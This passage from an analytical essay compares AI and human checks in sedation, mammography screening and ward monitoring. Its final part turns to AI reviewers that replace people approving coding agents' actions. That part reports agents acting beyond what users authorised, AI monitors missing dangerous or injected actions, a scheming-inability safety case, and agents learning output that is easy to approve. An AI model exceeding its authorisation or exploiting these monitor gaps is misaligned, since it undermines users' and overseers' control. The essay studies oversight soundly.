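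*Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* reports a later test of part of that explanation, in which nurses gave propofol themselves to low-risk patients under a protocol adapted from the machine's. Complication rates were similarly low with the nurses, the machine and the older drugs. The comparison was not randomised, since the nurses' patients were treated from December 2016, when SEDASYS was already off sale. But it suggests that careful dosing rules for propofol account for a good part of what the machine achieved.

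### Refusal, approval and withdrawal

An FDA advisory panel backed SEDASYS in May 2009 on condition that a three-person team be present, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. But the FDA refused approval in 2010 after anaesthesiologists' groups raised safety concerns, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. Canada and Europe approved the machine the same year. Ethicon appealed the FDA's decision through a rarely used process, and the agency approved SEDASYS on 3 May 2013.

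The approval covered only two procedures, and only adults who were healthy or had mild illness, although the trial had also included sicker patients. Becker's ASC's *FDA Approves Sedasys Computer Assisted System for GI Propofol Sedation* reports that Ethicon said it would offer the machine only where an anaesthesia professional was "immediately available for assistance or consultation". This condition meant somebody could rescue a patient who stopped breathing, which the machine could not do. It also weakened the economic case, because a clinic still needed a specialist nearby.

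Gizmodo reported that four hospitals were using SEDASYS by mid-2015. In May 2015, Ethicon began a recall that ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists as Class 1, the FDA's most serious category. Ethicon left the business in March 2016, which MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) attributed to poor sales and resistance from doctors and nurses. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether the machine was safe.

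It did end the search for an answer. The FDA had required two studies after approval and now lists both as terminated. One was a registry of patients in ordinary practice. The other, judging by its shortened title, concerned how users responded to the system, which is hardest to learn from a trial with attentive staff at eight centres.

### Two radiologists for every mammogram

Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. If either is worried, the case may go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work in Germany as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but radiologists are scarce.

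The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested using software to set how many people read each image. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at four sites in south-west Sweden. After a woman's mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each image for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. Images the software failed to score also went to two readers.

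For images scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but it hid the marks until the radiologists turned them on. They had instructions to read the image unaided first, which limits automation bias. The software deliberately showed them the risk score from the start, because Wolfe's experiments had shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Sorting the images put cancers together in a pile where they were fairly common, and showing the score let the radiologists know this. The drawback is that a reader who knows an image has a low score may look less hard, as participants in the nurse study did when a prediction was misleadingly reassuring.

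The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening round or within two years. These are screening's closest equivalent to a count of missed critical events, although some of the tumours appear and grow only after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported this result after all the women had completed two years of follow-up. The interval cancer counts in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

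| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

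Screening in the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The extra cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

### How narrowly the trial passed

MASAI's non-inferiority margin was relative. It allowed the new arrangement up to 20% more interval cancers, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, and the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 32 more.

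The best estimate is a 12% fall in interval cancers, but the confidence interval extends to an 18% rise. That range is wide because there were only 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women. With so few cancers, an AI arrangement exactly as good as two readers would have had only about a one in four chance of passing, by the usual approximation for a ratio of two counts. Raising that chance to 80% would have required roughly 537,000 women. MASAI passed because the AI group did somewhat better than the controls, and perhaps also because of some luck.

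The share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group 355, although randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same number of tumours. The other group presumably had some similar cancers that nobody had found yet. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group might never have caused illness, and finding those does harm through unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which makes substantial overdiagnosis less likely. The next screening rounds should make this clearer.

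An average can also hide a type of cancer that the software detects poorly. Invasive lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and screening found 31 of them in the AI group and 40 in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a regional programme that adopts the method could monitor it with little effort.

### The last reader stayed

In both groups of the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read each mammogram. The trial tested removing the second reader for more than nine in ten mammograms while giving the remaining reader the software's help. It provides no direct evidence on removing both readers.

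The radiologists ruled out many false alarms that the software could not. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose images the software put in its highest-risk 1%, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If the hospital had recalled every woman the software scored 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women instead of 1,110, and more than 3,300 of the 3,800 would have had no known cancer.

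Cancers with lower scores would also have been missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past screening images with the same version of Transpara that MASAI used. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. Without a reader for lower scores, about one in eight of the cancers found at screening would have been missed. Applying those shares to MASAI's control group gives a rough estimate of 228 of the 262 cancers found at screening and 42 of the 93 interval cancers, or 270 in total. The software alone would flag about as many cancers as two radiologists found, but not all the same ones, and with over three times the recalls. Further tests might also not have found the tumour in every flagged case.

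MASAI also did not test whether the second reader would still have been useful alongside the software, because no group had two readers and AI for every image. The new arrangement was at least as good as the old one, within the margin, but two readers with AI might have found more cancers than either.

Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the same 16 people read with AI in some sessions and kept practising without it in others. This made the comparison fair, because neither group had better radiologists, but it also meant that nobody in the trial had spent years reading only with the software. If skills fade, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they might, a single reader in 2030 could be a weaker check than the one in the trial. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI support, according to Lund University, so there will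 soon be readers with that experience to test.

### When the AI watches the nurses

Hospital wards also have software that warns when patients are getting worse. Researchers led by Columbia University developed CONCERN, which looks for signs that nurses are worried. Nurses tend to check more often, and at unusual times, on patients who worry them. CONCERN detects this pattern in patients' records and produces a risk score every hour.

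Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that, in a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients, the software detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods and cut the risk of death by over 35%. This is the university's own account, and the effect is surprisingly large for a warning score. The trial assigned groups of patients, not individuals, which suits monitoring because one nurse cannot easily work two ways at once. However, it also means the trial provides less evidence than one with the same number of independent patients. If 75 wards had each supplied 800 patients and the correlation within a ward were only 0.01, the correction described under sample size would make the 60,000 patients equivalent to about 6,700 independent ones.

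Both groups had nurses, so the trial supports adding CONCERN to a ward but provides no evidence about running the ward with fewer nurses. Removing nurses would be especially dangerous here because the software's input is their attention to patients. Sarah Rossetti, who led the study, says in the account from Columbia University Irving Medical Center that the system depends on the judgements nurses enter in the records. If a hospital cut its night staff because it had the software, the remaining nurses would visit each patient less often. Because the software treats frequent visits as a sign of worry, it could then give neglected patients lower scores even as their danger increased.

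Other systems depend less on nurses. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 systems in use. CONCERN was the only one whose variables were all captured by nurses. The other 11 all used blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and most added laboratory results. A sensor can take a patient's temperature, though on many wards a person still does.

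A hospital can check how much the software depends on staff entries before it puts any patient at risk. Investigators take stored records from patients who deteriorated, delete the entries that a smaller staff would not have made, and run the software again. If it misses many more of the emergencies, the plan has failed and the hospital has spent little to find out. If it still catches them, the hospital has a reason to test a smaller staff, but it doesn't yet know who will respond to the alarm.

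Such a test also needs an outcome that can't be called a success whether it rises or falls. Patients with CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, and the university presents this as part of a success, since fewer of them died. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated an alert at Stanford Hospital that brought the nurse and doctor together to discuss the patient. It counted fewer transfers to intensive care, emergency team calls and cardiac arrests as the benefit. Both readings are sensible, because an early warning can get a patient into intensive care in time or make the transfer unnecessary. But an applicant who wanted to replace nurses could call either a rise or a fall in transfers a success, so the plan should name deaths or cardiac arrests as the main measure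 before the test begins.

### Slow trials, new versions and rare harms

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported its main result in 2026. Most of that time was follow-up, and enrolling over 100,000 women took only 20 months, which weakens companies' objection that no software business can wait five years for permission. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent, the invitation letters explained the trial, and 172 women opted out. Before the main result, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, which found that screening with AI had detected no fewer cancers. The trial also saved radiologists 48,444 readings, so the programme got much of the benefit while it was still collecting the evidence.

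Where randomising is impractical, researchers can sometimes estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients on either side of its cut-off. Stanford's software sent its alert when a patient's risk score reached 65. Patients who peaked just below 65 are much like those who peaked just above it, but only the second group triggered an alert, so a sudden drop in emergencies at 65 is probably due to the alert. Gallo and colleagues found a drop of 10.4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 20.1. But only 963 of 9,938 patients were close enough to the cut-off to count in this estimate, and when the researchers added patients more than nine points away, the interval included zero. Deaths did not differ significantly.

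Screening programmes that copy MASAI will assign one reader to images just below a score of 10 and two readers to those just above. By following up women on either side of this cut-off, a large programme could estimate what the second reader adds at that level of risk without a new trial. This would not show what a reader adds for images with low scores, where a hospital would most like to remove the only reader.

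The complaint about versions is stronger. By the time MASAI reported, Transpara had moved from version 1.7 to at least 2.1. In the comparison of past images, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. An update that sends more cancers to two readers probably makes the MASAI arrangement safer, and requiring another trial of 100,000 women before anyone could use it would be hard to justify. But stored images cannot show how radiologists will react to the new scores. MASAI's image archive randomised women automatically, and a screening programme could leave that function on. After each update, it could assign half of its women to the old version and half to the new one for a year or two, with little extra work.

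Rare harms are the hardest of the three. If none of the 496 patients in the SEDASYS group had suffered a particular injury, that would rule out only rates above about one in 165. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no cases. Citeline estimated the machine's potential market at 15 million procedures in the United States. At a rate of one in 10,000, 1,500 patients would be injured.

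No company will run a trial of 30,000 sedations before it has sold anything, and regulators seldom ask for one. They usually approve a system based on more common warning signs, such as low oxygen, and rely on later studies to count rare injuries. This is reasonable if the studies are finished, but the SEDASYS studies stopped after the system had launched in a handful of hospitals. A regulator could make approval expire unless a set number of patients have entered the registry by a set date. The company would then have a reason to finish the study, and slow sales would delay wider approval instead of leaving the safety question open permanently.

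## AI reviewers that replace people approving software agents' actions

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that does a task by running commands, editing files and using other programs. A wrong command can delete data or publish a password, so many agents stop before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. The user acts as the human monitor. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell agents that write software, began letting a second AI model answer those requests.

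Anthropic calls its version auto mode. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI calls the version for its Codex agent Auto-review. In its documentation, OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent still needs approval for the same actions and only the approver changes.

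### People approve almost everything

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they do object when they have something they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

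Many users have stopped reviewing their agents' actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

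Developers may still monitor an agent after switching off approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. According to the study, researchers know little about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully are as careful with its requests for approval.

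### How often the AI reviewer is wrong

Claude Code allows some actions without review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For most others, an AI reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether the user authorised the action. The reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. A fast first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reviews those.

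Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, and needs approval only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an AI reviewer reduces requests to the user, using 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 refusals and asked the user after the other 3, so the user got 3 requests instead of 720.

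The companies published these error rates.

| Cases | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 10,000 actions from employees' own sessions | 0.4% | |
| Claude Code: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out | | 5.7% |
| Codex: requests that employees had approved | 0.9% | |
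| Codex: invented actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 9.7% |
| Codex: invented cases in which outside content tried to misdirect the agent | | 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic, because agents really attempted those actions, but it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

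To calculate its 0.9% figure, OpenAI counted an action as harmless if an employee approved it. But Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that tired or inexpert users approve actions without understanding them, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes may have been correct.

### Two tests of people and AI on the same actions

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the investigators replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The investigators then gave the same commands to the AI reviewer. The counts below are calculated from the totals that Anthropic published.

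| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI reviewer caught 89%. Using both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, but would have caught about 16 if the errors had been independent, so the commands that were hard for the AI reviewer were also harder than average for people.

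This test is better than most in the field because it planted one unannounced event per person, so everyone was facing a failure for the first time, and because some sessions were long enough to show fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no project or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than working developers. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the software or the testers in this test, and does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the software's 89% is much less certain than it would be with 1,053 independent cases.

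In the other test, people did far better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action, another had a model decide, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the seven, the model about 54%, and people who wrote rules about 40%. The six-point gap between the first two is too small to matter in a study of this size.

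Fatigue and the share of bad actions probably explain much of the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, too few to wear them out, and more than a third of these were excessive, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. People who screen airport bags or mammograms also catch a larger share of threats or cancers when these are more common. Neither study shows what experienced developers catch in their own work.

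### What the oversight papers argue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing AI agents as they do it. Nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail beforehand, so somebody has to judge its actions as it works. That takes attention, expertise and an understanding of what the agent is doing, all of which erode with long use of automation. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train agents on those approvals, and the training favours agents whose output is easy to approve without careful checking.

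Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Decades of research on automation support the claim that people lose skill and attention, and Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. For the long-term effects of agents on their users, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts. They present the feedback loop as a risk and have not observed it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and requires the user to follow a plan as it unfolds. They propose supporting human approvers with breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that reveal lapses in attention. Anthropic used similar evidence of fatigue to justify removing the approver, but its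 test measured people answering ordinary requests, so it can't show how well they would do with that support.

Gaube and colleagues list conditions for oversight that help explain the low catch rate. Overseers need the means to intervene and the right information, and they must notice that information and interpret it correctly. A user can refuse an approval request with one key but often lacks the right information, because the request shows a command and not its effects. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish overseeing single outputs as they happen from overseeing the system over time. They say that overseeing single outputs may be infeasible where many agents work together, and in that case suggest limiting in advance what the agents can do. By that reasoning, a person who no longer approves commands could still review logs and change the limits.

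An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows the problem with relying on claims about human oversight that nobody has measured. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it had harmful goals. It reasoned partly that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth.

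Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, argue that the safety case relied on human oversight without justification. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. It also gave no evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, so the safety case relied on a human baseline that nobody had measured. Barrett and colleagues cite cases where ordinary oversight failed. In 2012, one faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and can all make the same mistake at once because they share the same model. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses,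 but Barrett and colleagues say it did not resolve them.

### Listing the approver's duties

An employer that wants to replace its approvers can begin by listing what they do, as a railroad would. The assignments below are suggestions based on what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their reviewers.

| Approver's duty | Who would take it over | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop commands that destroy or leak data | AI reviewer | Seeded requests |
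| Check that the user really asked for the action | AI reviewer, which makes many of its errors here | Seeded requests that go slightly beyond a vague instruction |
| Remember facts that nobody has written down, such as who else uses a database | AI reviewer, if somebody writes them down | The same command where it is safe and where it isn't |
| Notice that the agent has misunderstood the task | The user, who may no longer be watching | Give the agent a wrong goal and time the user's response |
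| Decide what to do after a refusal | The user | Staged refusals |

### A baseline and a margin

An employer can measure the baseline during developers' ordinary work by having the software show them seeded requests, which are dangerous commands that do nothing if approved. Anthropic estimates that developers answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. If 100 developers each answer 100 a day, and one in 200 is seeded, the employer collects answers to 1,200 seeded requests in 24 working days. That is enough for one arm of the earlier sample-size example, even allowing for the correlation between one person's answers.

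Mitchell and colleagues point out that planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate staff. Developers who fear being rated will watch for the planted requests, so the employer should report results only for groups.

The usual margin doesn't work here. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, an AI reviewer that catches 9% would pass with a five-point margin. People at the end of a long session catch only 5%, so a reviewer that catches nothing would pass if compared with them. Matching the present approvers is far too easy, which is a case for adding a fixed limit on the share of dangerous commands missed. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the commands in the test, with an interval from about 9% to 13% if all the commands were different. It would pass a limit of 15% and fail one of 10%.

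A careful human approver is a better baseline for serious actions. Investigators could create this baseline by giving rested developers a few requests at a time, with a plain description of what each command would change. Anthropic concedes that its auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

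The limit for false alarms affects the limit for misses. Anthropic's first check, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. That may be a good trade-off for everyday coding, since the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false block. On a system that holds customers' records, an employer might accept 21 times as many false blocks to reduce the misses.

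### Tests with working developers

The main trial would randomly assign developers' sessions to manual approval or the AI reviewer for several weeks, using copies of their real systems. Anthropic has compared real sessions, using another AI model to grade the harm. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

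The trial should count dangerous actions per completed task as well as per request, because removing approvals changes how much the agent does. In the test with paid testers, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the software let through 116, about one eighth as many. If developers then had agents do eight times as much risky work, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude already works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default.

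The cases that an AI reviewer returns to a person need their own test. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, by which time the user may have been doing something else for an hour. Yan did not find that people judge a few selected requests more carefully than a constant stream. Participants with standing rules answered about 11 requests instead of 18 and let more excessive actions through. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

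Investigators should stage refusals by the AI reviewer, some correct and some mistaken, while the developer is busy with other work. They should record how often the developer overrides a correct refusal, how often she accepts a mistaken one, and how long she takes to understand what the agent was doing.

### Where the methods do not carry over

AI reviewers change so quickly that a five-week test with human subjects and planted requests may end after the version being tested has been replaced. Anthropic strengthened its reviewer during a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, and the share of staged attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. An outside firm compared the Anthropic and OpenAI products as of 17 July, but OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August. An employer can quickly test a new reviewer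 on stored commands, but the agent changes too, and the stored commands contain only the old agent's mistakes.

The agent and its reviewer can make the same errors, since the same company usually builds both. If both misread a vague instruction in the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. Testers can't measure this by inserting commands that people wrote, because the agent didn't choose them. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real excessive actions but 5.7% of invented data leaks. Shared errors could explain the difference, but so could the real cases being harder. Investigators could test which explanation is right by checking whether the reviewer misses fewer equally difficult mistakes when another company's agent makes them.

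A reactor crew faces a long but finite list of accidents, whereas a software agent can do nearly anything the user's account allows. No set of test cases can represent all the harm an agent could do, so the measured miss rate depends heavily on which cases the investigators choose. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand report of an independent test, gives a miss rate of 81% for Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Anthropic's figure of 11% is for clearly dangerous commands, so the two don't conflict, and neither predicts the miss rate an ordinary user should expect.

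No approval body can refuse to let an AI reviewer replace people. Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and changed its own default. The EU AI Act's oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, which probably leaves out most coding agents. Barrett and colleagues could criticise DeepMind's safety case but not reject it, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to release the model. Large customers come closest to being an approval body. Anthropic delayed the new default for enterprise customers so that they could review it, and their administrators can turn auto mode off. They could ask for seeded test results from their own staff before leaving it on, but a person working alone has only the company's figures.

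### Is a comparison with people pointless?

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that agents soon write more code than people can thoroughly check. The same is true of approvals. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would need six hours. Nobody will do that carefully every day, so a careful person is an unrealistic baseline for an AI reviewer. In practice users switch the checks off, and any reasonably accurate reviewer is better than none.

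This argument is largely right for routine requests. The software caught 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved and missed only 6 that the testers refused. Even a much more careful group of developers would probably not reverse that result.

Comparing AI reviewers with human ones doesn't require people to review every request. Careful reviewers could check 1,200 sampled requests in 40 hours, at two minutes each. People have to review a sample anyway, because an error rate means little until they have decided which actions were dangerous, and users' own approvals are a poor guide to that.

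The volume argument is also weakest where mistakes do the most harm, since actions such as deleting a production database or changing who has access to it are rare enough for a person to consider carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review such changes. People could keep reviewing plans too, because there are far fewer plans than commands and users already reject many of them. However, they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers tend to assume the agent will do what its plan describes. An employer could test this division of work by planting dangerous steps in some plans and having the agent depart from others after approval.
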